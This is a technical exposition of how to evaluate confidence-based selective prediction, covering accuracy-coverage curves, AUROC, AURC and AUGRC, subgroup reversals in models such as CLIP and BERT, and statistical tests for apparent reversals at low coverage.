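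The table shows four rankings of 300 answers. Each has three bands of 100 answers, with one score per band, and 235 right answers in total.

| Right answers in each band, most confident first | Selective accuracy at coverage 1/3 | At coverage 2/3 | At full coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 80, 60 | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.783 | 0.73 |
| 80, 95, 60 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.783 | 0.63 |
| 90, 75, 70 | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.783 | 0.63 |
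| 80, 78, 77 | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.52 |

The 80, 95, 60 ranking shows how the AUROC figures are calculated. Its 235 right answers and 65 wrong ones form 15,275 right-wrong pairs. The 80 right answers in the top band outrank the 45 wrong answers below them, giving 3,600 pairs. The 95 right answers in the middle band outrank the 40 wrong ones in the bottom band, giving another 3,800. The remaining 4,475 pairs fall within a single band and count half. The total is 9,637.5, and dividing by 15,275 gives an AUROC of 0.63.

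Swapping the top two bands of the 95, 80, 60 ranking lowers the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. The reversal shows that the fault is among the most confident answers, which the AUROC can't show because it averages over the whole ranking. The 90, 75, 70 ranking has exactly the same AUROC as the swapped 80, 95, 60 ranking, but its bands are in the correct order and it is weak because they differ less in accuracy. A user who accepted only the top third of answers would get 90% right with the 90, 75, 70 ranking and 80% with the 80, 95, 60 ranking.

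A curve can also be monotone when confidence is almost unrelated to correctness. With the 80, 78, 77 ranking, declining two thirds of the questions raises accuracy only from 78.3% to 80%. The curve passes the monotonicity test, but the ranking's AUROC of 0.52 shows how weak the link is. The 80, 95, 60 ranking fails the test but is much more useful at two-thirds coverage, where its accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 79% for the 80, 78, 77 ranking.

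### The area under the risk curve

The AURC averages selective risk over all coverages. It depends partly on the model's accuracy, so researchers often subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. The difference, called the excess AURC (E-AURC), equals the average gap that Rabanser and Papernot measure.

The subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. For a model with accuracy $a$ and a large number of answers, an uninformative score has an expected AURC of $1-a$, and a perfect ranking has an AURC of $(1-a)+a\ln a$. The E-AURC of an uninformative score is therefore $-a\ln a$, which is 0.31 at 60% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. In Rabanser and Papernot's results on the MMLU test, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was 59.6% accurate and had an E-AURC of 0.107, while the 12-billion-parameter model was 74.5% accurate and had an E-AURC of 0.082. These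 E-AURCs are about 35% and 37% of the values for an uninformative score at the same accuracies, 0.308 and 0.219. The larger model's E-AURC was therefore lower because the model was more accurate, and its ranking was no better.

An average over coverages can also mislead someone who needs only one of them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have the better area under the curve because it is best at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet be worse at 80%. Every measure based only on which answers are right also counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one makes its more serious errors at higher confidence than the other.

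### Generalized risk and the AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the AURC itself. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. They consider it the right quantity at a single threshold, for example when telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has accepted. For comparing methods over all thresholds, they want the chance that a random case is both accepted and wrong. They call this the generalized risk:

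$$G(c)=\frac{\text{number of wrong answers accepted at coverage }c}{N}=c\times\text{selective risk at }c$$

The area under this curve is the AUGRC. It is easiest to understand by drawing two answers at random, one to set the threshold and one to test against it. The AUGRC is the chance that the tested answer is wrong and ranks at least as high as the threshold answer. If the threshold answer is right, this has probability $(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)$. If both are wrong, the tested answer ranks higher half the time, which adds $(1-a)^2/2$. With acc for full-coverage accuracy,

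$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The area is 0 for a model that is always right and 0.5 for one that is always wrong. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that two ways of adding up the area on a finite test set differ by the error rate divided by twice the number of items, which can change a comparison when the areas are close.

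Traub and colleagues want a measure that improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. The AUGRC's formula guarantees this. The AURC does not always do this, because it weights errors near the top of the ranking so heavily. The next table shows the AURC's failure by adding a ranking with 95, 62 and 78 right answers, whose curve is monotone.

| Right answers in each band | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
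|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 80, 60 | 0.73 | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| 90, 75, 70 | 0.63 | 0.148 | 0.086 |
| 80, 95, 60 | 0.63 | 0.177 | 0.086 |
| 95, 62, 78 | 0.61 | 0.139 | 0.089 |
| 80, 78, 77 | 0.52 | 0.207 | 0.105 |

The 95, 62, 78 ranking has the same accuracy as the 80, 95, 60 ranking and a lower AUROC, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a similar real case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where a few confident errors gave the method with higher accuracy and higher AUROC the worse AURC. They also compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the three top-ranked scores on five of them.

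That is a good reason to use the AUGRC as a general benchmark score, but which ranking is better for a particular user depends on the coverage they need. At one-third coverage, the 95, 62, 78 ranking gives 95% accuracy and the 80, 95, 60 ranking gives 80%. At two-thirds coverage, they give 78.5% and 87.5%.

The AUGRC does not help detect reversals. Each newly accepted answer adds either one error or none, so generalized risk can never fall as coverage rises. For the 80, 95, 60 ranking, it goes from 0.067 to 0.083 to 0.217, and the reversal shows up only as a flatter stretch in the middle. The area doesn't reveal the reversal either, because it depends only on accuracy and AUROC. It is identical for the 80, 95, 60 ranking and the 90, 75, 70 ranking, although only the first has a reversal. The most confident answers also have little effect on generalized risk. If accuracy among the top 1% of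 answers dropped from 100% to 50%, generalized risk at that coverage would rise by only 0.005.

One advantage of the generalized risk curve is that its shape can reveal an inversion even where the accuracy-coverage curve stays monotone. The risk curve's slope is one minus marginal accuracy, so with unlimited data a correct ranking gives a curve that never becomes less steep, and a flatter stretch after a steeper one indicates an inversion. The bands with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 have slopes of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the drop from 0.4 to 0.3 shows that the last two bands are in the wrong order.

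The table compares the measures, assuming enough data for chance to play little part.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | Confidence that is too high or too low on average within a bin | Misranking within a bin; whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones |
| AUROC | How well the scores separate right from wrong answers overall | Where in the ranking the errors are; how accurate the model is |
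| AURC | High selective risk, with most weight on confident errors | Whether low accuracy or poor ranking is the cause; the shape of the curve |
| E-AURC | Average distance from a perfect ranking | The shape of the curve; it also still varies with accuracy |
| AUGRC | Average rate of accepted errors, combining accuracy and AUROC | Any reversal that leaves accuracy and AUROC the same |
| Ranking error at a given coverage | Accuracy lost there by accepting the wrong items | Misranking that does not change which items the system accepts; it also requires each item's true chance of being right |
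| A reversal in the accuracy-coverage curve | Coverages at which the added answers are more accurate than those already accepted | Inversions too small to lift the running average; scores with almost no information; wrongly scaled confidence |

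## How confident errors and subgroups turn the curve

A small number of confident errors can be enough to cause a reversal, and they often come from a particular kind of input.

### Comparing two tails

The margin of an answer is its confidence score, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. This definition requires a score that is never negative. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) converts the softmax probability $p$ of a two-class model into the score $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The score is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, about 1 when $p$ is 0.88 and about 2 when $p$ is 0.98. The conversion is strictly increasing, so it leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged.

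Let $F(x)$ be the share of answers with a margin of $x$ or less. At threshold $t$, the system gives the right answers with margins above $t$ and the wrong answers with margins below $-t$, and declines everything in between. Selective accuracy is therefore

$$A(t)=\frac{1-F(t)}{F(-t)+1-F(t)}$$

and the denominator is coverage. The curve compares the two tails of the margin distribution, with right answers in the right tail and wrong answers in the left.

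A stricter threshold trims both tails. Writing $f$ for the density of margins, Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every $t\ge 0$,

$$\frac{f(-t)}{F(-t)}\ \ge\ \frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

Each side of the inequality is the rate at which a tail shrinks, as a proportion of what remains. So raising the threshold helps as long as it removes a larger proportion of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. This is equivalent to the earlier slope rule, because marginal accuracy at threshold $t$ is $f(t)/(f(t)+f(-t))$, and the inequality holds exactly when that is at most $A(t)$.

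### A small cluster of confident errors

Suppose 95% of a model's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% follow a normal distribution with mean −4 and standard deviation 0.5, so nearly all of them are confident errors. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. For a two-class model that uses the score above, the second column gives the softmax probability at each threshold.

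| Threshold | Softmax probability | Right answers given, share of all items | Wrong answers given, share of all items | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.799 | 0.051 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.151 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes 28% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, so accuracy improves. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes only 2% of the remaining wrong answers but 41% of the right ones, so accuracy falls. By then almost all the low-confidence errors are gone, and the confident ones are still far above the threshold.

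Someone who looked only at coverages above 90% would see a healthy curve, with accuracy rising from 0.93 to a peak of 0.94 as the model declines its least confident answers. Below that, accuracy drops as coverage shrinks, to a low of 0.42 at a coverage of about 2%. (In theory it then recovers, because the larger group has the wider spread and eventually dominates the extreme scores. But the threshold that brings accuracy back to 95% accepts only 3 answers in 100,000.)

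If a share $q$ of all items are errors that score above the threshold, selective accuracy at coverage $c$ can be at most $1-q/c$. With $q=0.05$, that limit is 0.94 at a coverage of 0.85 and 0.75 at a coverage of 0.20, very close to the figures in the table. A cluster one tenth the size would produce the same limits at one tenth of the coverage, so a handful of confident errors can go unnoticed at high coverage.

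The AUROC in this example is about 0.32, well below chance, because the cluster contains 70% of the model's errors. If the model also made many low-confidence errors, the AUROC would be much higher, but the limit of $1-q/c$ would be the same.

*ShiftGuard* compares two confidence scores whose confident errors make a difference only at stricter thresholds. An image classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. At 90% coverage, a score based on entropy (how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes) let through 281 of these errors, and a score that combined three signals let through 286. At 50% coverage, where each score kept only the answers it ranked as most confident, the entropy score let through 8 errors and the combined score let through 34, over four times as many. Neither score shows a reversal at these coverages.

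### When full-coverage accuracy decides the direction

Jones and colleagues looked for shapes of the margin distribution that guarantee a curve with no turns. Their main condition is left-log-concavity, meaning that $\log F$ is concave to the left of the mean. If you move left from the mean in equal steps, each step then cuts off at least as large a proportion of the remaining tail as the step before.

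A normal distribution has this property. If you move out from the mean in both directions, one standard deviation at a time, the first three steps remove 68%, 86% and 94% of the remaining probability. The Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, does not have it. The first three one-unit steps from its center remove 50%, 41% and 31%.

If the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, full-coverage accuracy determines the direction of the whole curve. As the threshold gets stricter, accuracy never falls if full-coverage accuracy is at least one half, and never rises if it is below one half.

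To see why, let $\mu$ be the mean. By symmetry, the right tail above $t$ is as large as the left tail below $2\mu-t$, so the ratio of wrong answers to right ones is

$$\frac{F(-t)}{F(2\mu-t)}$$

Both quantities are now left tails of the same distribution. If full-coverage accuracy is above one half, $\mu$ is positive and the tail of wrong answers starts farther out. Raising $t$ moves both starting points left at the same speed, and left-log-concavity makes the farther tail shrink faster in proportion, so the share of wrong answers drops. If $\mu$ is negative, the right answers are farther out and disappear faster. (This covers thresholds beyond the mean. Lower thresholds need a slightly different argument, with the same result.)

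The switch from rising to falling accuracy is abrupt. When margins are normally distributed with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1, accuracy is 0.60 at threshold 0, 0.68 at threshold 1 and 0.77 at threshold 2. When the mean is −0.25, accuracy at the same thresholds is 0.40, 0.32 and 0.23.

Jones and colleagues also prove a converse. If a symmetric distribution is not left-log-concave, it can be shifted so that full-coverage accuracy is at least one half and the curve still has a reversal. With Cauchy margins centred on 1, for example, accuracy rises from 0.75 at full coverage to 0.77 at 65% coverage, then falls to 0.65 at 23% and 0.55 at 6%. The curve falls without a separate cluster of errors because the distribution's tails are so heavy that right and wrong answers are almost equally common at extreme scores.

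Real margins are often lopsided, so the paper extends the result to a family of skewed distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold in the symmetric version, it still rises after a longer right tail is added, and if it falls, it still falls after a longer left tail is added. The theorem does not determine how the curve behaves for a model that is mostly right but has a long left tail, which is the case that matters most for confident errors. Jones and colleagues left open which margin distributions produce curves that change direction. Their inequality identifies every turn once the whole distribution is known, and Doku's condition does the same for bands of scores, but neither describes which shapes cause a turn.

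*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies what goes wrong when a system picks the best of several outputs using an imperfect score, which it models as true quality plus independent noise. It proves that expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the noise has a log-concave density. If answers are simply right or wrong, log-concave noise therefore guarantees that higher-scored answers are at least as likely to be right, which makes the curve monotone. For any other noise, expected quality falls as the score rises over some range for at least one two-valued distribution of quality. The curve can still be monotone despite such a fall. The model also assumes that right and wrong answers have the same noise distribution, so it excludes a cluster of unusually confident errors.

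The one-half rule does not apply to every system. Doku's hospital system was wrong in most encounters, yet its accuracy rose with stricter thresholds. It chose among 12 care pathways, so being right about a third of the time was far better than guessing, and the margins need not be symmetric. With two classes, accuracy below one half is worse than a coin toss. DeepSeek-R1's reversal showed that high accuracy does not guarantee a good curve either.

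### A reversed group behind a monotone average

Accuracy below one half is rare for a whole dataset but fairly common for a group within it. For example, two equally large groups might have normally distributed margins with standard deviation 1 and means of 2 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The combined distribution has two humps but is symmetric, and Jones and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is left-log-concave.

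| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

As coverage falls, overall accuracy rises steadily, but accuracy on group B falls. Overall accuracy rises because group B makes up a shrinking share of the answers. A monotone overall curve is therefore no evidence that confidence tracks correctness within each group, and the only way to find out is to draw a separate curve for each group.

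Jones and colleagues did this for five datasets in 2020, using image networks and BERT, an early language model. They chose datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right label, so a model can do well on average by relying on that feature. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and a model that relies on the background tends to misclassify waterbirds on land. The table shows the group with the lowest full-coverage accuracy in each dataset.

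| Dataset | Task | Worst group | Its accuracy as the threshold gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, from photographs | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not, from X-rays | Effusion without a support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
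| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Neutral pairs with negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy improved with stricter thresholds on all five datasets. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was below 50% at full coverage and fell as thresholds rose, as the theorem predicts for symmetric margins. On three others, Stanford AI Lab reports that the worst group gained at most 10 points before coverage became so low that the estimates were noisy. On MultiNLI, as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

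On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups were more than 50% accurate at full coverage, but their margins had a longer left tail than right. The skewness of the margins, which measures asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric distribution, was −0.30 on Waterbirds and −0.33 on CheXpert-device. The theory does not settle mixed cases like these. The 95-to-5 mixture above has a skewness of about −2, so the curve can turn even when the margins are much less asymmetric.

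The average could easily hide this. The worst groups made up about 1% of the training examples in CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, and 5% in CheXpert-device. For Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the paper weights the average by each group's share of the training examples, so the worst group has little effect on it.

Jones and colleagues also estimated how accurate the system would be on the worst group if answers were selected without regard to group. At each threshold, their reference keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but picks them at random. In the two-group example, the system keeps 71% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones at threshold 1. Applying those rates to group B would raise its accuracy from 0.31 to 0.42, but its actual accuracy drops to 0.18. The real models also did substantially worse than this reference on their worst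 groups. When Jones and colleagues replaced the softmax score with one based on randomly switching off units, they found similar patterns and slightly worse results.

To match the reference just above threshold zero, the worst group must have proportionately more barely confident answers, because raising the threshold removes those first. If its error rate is 35% and the error rate elsewhere is 5%, the density of its margins at zero must be at least seven times that of the other groups. If the groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the worst group can't do better than the reference at any threshold. Jones and colleagues use this to explain the CheXpert-device result.

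### The same birds with newer models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated the Waterbirds test with three models that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They did not train the models on the dataset. One set of descriptions named "waterbird" and "landbird", and the other named 200 species, which gave better accuracy. They measured confidence as the gap between the two class scores, which ranks answers exactly as softmax does when there are two classes. The table compares accuracy at thresholds set for 90% and 70% coverage.

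| Descriptions | Model | Worst group, 90% → 70% coverage | Overall, 90% → 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain names | OpenAI CLIP | 42.8% → 39.2% | 72.1% → 75.4% |
| Two plain names | LAION CLIP | 27.0% → 21.4% | 62.8% → 65.3% |
| Two plain names | SigLIP | 48.8% → 47.3% | 85.4% → 89.7% |
| 200 species | OpenAI CLIP | 69.4% → 76.0% | 87.4% → 93.1% |
| 200 species | LAION CLIP | 70.0% → 78.6% | 90.0% → 95.0% |
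| 200 species | SigLIP | 93.3% → 96.5% | 97.2% → 99.3% |

All six results fit the one-half rule. A stricter threshold lowered the worst group's accuracy when it was below 50%, though only slightly for SigLIP, and raised it when it was above 50%. Overall accuracy rose in every case.

The rule still depends on the confidence score. When Sahoo and colleagues used the larger of the two class scores as the confidence, without subtracting the smaller, OpenAI CLIP's worst-group accuracy with plain names rose from 47.5% to 49.6% between the same two thresholds. The model's answers were the same with either confidence score, but overall accuracy at 70% coverage was slightly lower with this one, at 74.1% compared with 75.4%.

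Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird onto different backgrounds and measured how much the gap changed. Swapping between land and water changed it 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as swapping between backgrounds of the same type. This suggests that the gap misleads because it can be large when the background matches the chosen label, even if the bird does not. They caution that pasted images may differ from natural ones.

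### Other sources of misranking, and possible remedies

A group's curve can also be reversed because the model learned to estimate uncertainty mostly from other people's data. Shah and colleagues built a small example with numerical predictions and a 90% majority. As one input grows, outcomes become less predictable for the majority and more predictable for the minority. A single uncertainty estimate mostly follows the majority, so stricter thresholds keep the minority's least predictable cases and raise its average error. Leaving that input out of the uncertainty estimate fixes the minority's curve but slightly increases the overall error. They found a similar reversal in real data on medical expenses, where declining more cases improved predictions for women, the majority, and worsened them for men.

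Some confident errors are due to wrong labels in the dataset. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at low coverage for two MultiNLI groups, even with a model trained to perform more equally across groups. Of the 20 highest-confidence examples they inspected from those groups, 17 were mislabeled. It therefore makes sense to read the highest-confidence examples before attributing such a drop to the confidence score.

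That model was trained with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This greatly reduced the differences in full-coverage accuracy between groups. Worst-group accuracy then consistently improved with stricter thresholds, at a rate close to the group-blind reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The training objective did not include the shape of the curve, but training made the groups' margin distributions much more alike. The main drawback of group DRO is that someone has to identify the relevant groups and label every training example with its group.

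*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) applies a condition called sufficiency to the confidence score itself. Answers with the same confidence must be equally accurate in every group. If accuracy also rises with confidence, more confident answers are more accurate within each group, so no group can have a reversal.

Another approach is to limit each group's error rate directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this, but notes that groups with high error rates then get fewer answers. The drop can be large even without a reversal. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven language models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, so confidence was still informative in the African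 languages, but much less than in English. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Rescaling confidence separately for each language did not raise the 7.6% figure, because it kept the answers in the same order.

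## Why fluctuations gather at low coverage, and how to test them

A dip at the left end of the curve may come from a cluster of confident errors or from a single unlucky answer. The two can look the same because the left end averages so few answers.

### Sampling error at each coverage

On a test of $N$ items, the point at coverage $c$ is an average over $cN$ answers. If each of those answers has a chance $a$ of being right, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy that unlimited data would give) is

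$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{cN}}$$

The table gives its value for a test of 1,000 items and an accuracy of 90%.

| Coverage | Answers | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so at 5% coverage, a measured accuracy anywhere from about 82% to 98% is compatible with a true accuracy of 90%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

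Accuracy is usually higher among the most confident answers, which makes the standard error smaller. At 99% accuracy, it is 1.4 points for 50 answers. But the standard error formula is least reliable for these answers. If the top 20 are all right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and so does resampling them. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from 83% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of interval on small samples with high proportions. It corrects resampling by adding one or two imaginary right answers and the same number of imaginary wrong ones.

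*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies models that may abstain from scientific questions, uses a bound that holds whatever the model's true accuracy. With $n$ answers above a confidence threshold fixed in advance, the chance that measured accuracy is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. At 95% confidence, measured accuracy can be off by up to 19 points with 50 answers and 4.3 points with 1,000. The paper concludes that evaluation should focus on moderate coverage.

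A test on medical exam questions in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* shows how easily small counts can mislead. The paper compares ways of training a language model to state its confidence. For each of the two methods that could reach 75% accuracy on 1,272 questions, it chose a threshold that did so, then applied that threshold to 1,273 new questions. A method that rewards calibration got 17 out of 21 right on the first set (81.0% accuracy at 1.7% coverage) and 13 out of 18 on the second (72.2% at 1.4%). The paper's own method, which rewards good ranking, got 30 out of 38 right (78.9%) on each set.

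The first method missed the target by one answer, since 14 out of 18 would have been 78%, and its drop of 9 points has a standard error of about 14 points. The paper nevertheless presents this as a difference in how well the two methods generalise. It also says that the first method's risk falls to about 15% and then "bounces back" as coverage shrinks further. If the chosen threshold was the loosest one that met the target, this whole reversal lies within the first 21 answers.

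### One early error, one long dip

Traub and colleagues show that an error at rank $k$ adds $1/t$ to the selective risk at every rank $t \ge k$. An error in tenth place lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points after 10 answers, 5 after 20 and 1 after 100. Neighbouring points on the curve share nearly all their answers, so accuracy that stays low over a long stretch may result from one mistake.

The same arithmetic determines how much an early error matters to the AURC. Averaging its effect over all ranks gives it a weight of

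$$\sum_{t=k}^{N}\frac{1}{t}\approx\ln\frac{N}{k}$$

relative to an average weight of 1. With 1,000 items, the weight is 7.5 for an error in first place, 4.7 in tenth, 2.3 in hundredth and 0.7 in the middle. One error in first place costs as much as eleven in the middle, which is the imbalance that the AUGRC removes.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the exact weight when data are unlimited, with $k/N$ replaced by the fraction of the population ranked from the top down to the item. They also show that estimates from finite samples are generally biased. In a test of 100 items, no error can have a weight above 5.2, but with unlimited data every error in the top 0.1% has a weight of at least 6.9.

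### A score equal to the true chance of being right

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the model's chance of being right falls evenly from 1 on the first to 0.6 on the last, and the confidence score equals that chance. No score could rank the answers better with the information available. With unlimited data, accuracy would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.8 as coverage rises.

In a real test of 1,000 items, the first error typically comes around rank 59. About 740 right answers follow it, and each one raises the curve slightly, so nearly three quarters of the steps on the curve go up. The curve still falls overall because a wrong answer lowers it more than a right answer raises it, nine times as much when running accuracy is 0.9.

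Plotting fewer points removes most, but not all, of these rises. In this example, the top 100 answers are more accurate than the top 50 in about 12% of tests. In roughly one test in twelve, at least one of the first 20 answers is wrong. This lowers measured accuracy at rank 20 to 95% or lower, when the true accuracy there is above 99.5%, and the recovery afterwards looks like a reversal.

### Four images in CIFAR-10

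Traub and colleagues give a real example from the CIFAR-10 photographs. The confidence score came from DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain. The classifier made 446 errors on the test set, and its selective risk curve has four sharp peaks below a coverage of about 0.27. They trace each peak to a single error.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a coverage of 0.27 is about 2,700 answers, and those four errors leave accuracy at about 99.85%. On an accuracy-coverage curve, the peaks would appear as dips, and every rise before that coverage would be a recovery from one of the four errors.

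Traub and colleagues found that the images behind the most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the network may have been right, or there may have been no clear right answer. They suggest that the AURC could amplify the effect of faulty labels. Any reading of the curve's left end could do the same.

Wrong labels account for a larger share of the apparent errors where the model makes few errors of its own. If a model is truly right on 99.9% of its 1,000 most confident answers, and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, the test will show about six errors, five of them caused by wrong labels.

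Randomly scattered label errors can cause dips by chance, but not a reversal that would persist with unlimited data. If the same small share of labels is wrong at every level of confidence, a band of more accurate answers still has higher measured accuracy. Label errors can cause a lasting reversal only if they are more common among the model's most confident answers. This may have happened in the two MultiNLI groups where Jones and colleagues found 17 of 20 high-confidence examples mislabelled.

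### Tied scores

Software that draws a curve one answer at a time must order tied answers somehow, and it often keeps the order of the data file. Suppose 100 answers share the top score and 90 of them are right. After 20 answers, selective accuracy could be anything from 50% to 100%, depending only on the file's order. If the file lists hard questions before easy ones, the curve will show a smooth, convincing reversal unrelated to confidence.

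When answers have tied confidence scores, the curve is defined only at coverage levels that include every answer in each tied group. Averaging over many random orders of the tied answers fills in the line between these points. Within each group, the average moves in only one direction, so it adds no reversals.

Language models often give many answers the same confidence. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, a model trained only for correctness stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong, on questions where all three trained models were right or all three were wrong. On the medical questions, its accuracy was only 66.6% even at a threshold of 1.0, the strictest possible. The paper reports that this method's risk often stays flat or increases at low coverage, and attributes this to inconsistent confidence. With so many ties, the low-coverage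 part of a curve drawn one answer at a time would mostly reflect the order of the answers in the file.

Ties may also explain a puzzling result in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, where the accuracy of the small Gemma 3 1B model rose from 60.3% at full coverage to 81.1% at 10% coverage. The paper calls this gain an artefact of the model's low base rate of correct answers, because the confidence interval for one of its screening statistics includes zero. But a low base rate can't by itself raise expected accuracy, since an uninformative score leaves the expected curve flat.

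Sampling error is an unlikely explanation too. The same paper reports an accuracy of 11.3% for DeepSeek-R1 at 10% coverage, which requires at least 53 answers (6 correct). If both models answered the same questions, Gemma's gain is about three standard errors, and DeepSeek-R1's reversal is far too large to be sampling error. Both results are worth checking for ties, though. If many answers have tied confidence scores and the file isn't in random order, the curve could show a large gain even when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

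### A test procedure

Suppose 42 of a model's 50 most confident answers are right, and so are 141 of the next 150. Accuracy rises from 84% after 50 answers to 91.5% after 200. The following steps test whether the rise is more than chance.

1. **Fix the minimum coverage and the bands before looking at the results.** If all 200 answers had the same 91.5% chance of being right, a curve drawn from the first answer would still have a rise of 7.5 points or more in over a third of tests. Most of these rises follow an error among the first five answers, which drags accuracy down to 80% or less. A sensible minimum depends on how small a reversal matters. For a standard error of 2 points at 90% accuracy, the first band needs 225 answers. No band should split a group of tied scores.

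2. **Compare separate bands and report their counts.** The top 50 and the top 200 have 50 answers in common, so the right comparison is between the top 50 and the next 150. Their accuracies are 84% and 94%, and together they are 91.5% accurate. The difference, divided by its standard error, is

$$z=\frac{0.94-0.84}{\sqrt{0.915\times 0.085\times\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{150}\right)}}\approx 2.2$$

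If the two bands were equally accurate, the normal approximation gives a 1.4% chance of a difference this large in this direction. But there are only 17 errors, so the approximation is rough. Fisher's exact test, which accounts for every way of dividing the 17 errors between the bands, gives 3.4%.

3. **Bootstrap the curve.** Draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, keeping each item's score and correctness together. Redraw the curve and record the rise between the two chosen coverages. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values gives an interval for the rise. In the example it would run from about −1 to 16 points, so it just includes zero.

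4. **Simulate from the best monotone fit.** This fit is isotonic regression, which merges groups of answers wherever a lower-ranked group is more accurate. The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Then toss a weighted coin for each answer, using its fitted accuracy as the chance of being right, and redraw the curve. The p-value is the share of simulated curves whose largest rise, beyond the minimum coverage, is at least as large as the observed one.

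5. **Correct for the number of places searched.** If someone picked the two bands as the most striking of ten pairs, a simple Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by ten. The exact test's 3.4% becomes 34%, which is no evidence of a reversal.

The bootstrap works poorly at the lowest coverage. If the most confident answer is wrong, about 63% of resampled test sets will contain it, and their curves will all start at zero accuracy. Traub and colleagues compared confidence scores using 500 bootstrap samples, then ran a significance test across the samples with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Drawing more bootstrap samples makes such a test more significant, even though the test set hasn't grown. The spread of the bootstrap values is a safer guide to the uncertainty.

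*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses the pool-adjacent-violators fit to draw calibration diagrams without choosing bins by hand. In the example with two bands, the fit gives all 200 answers an accuracy of 91.5%. When each answer is simulated as correct with that probability, the bands differ by at least 10 points in 2.3% of simulations, which lies between the two p-values in step 2. Searching over many points would raise this percentage.

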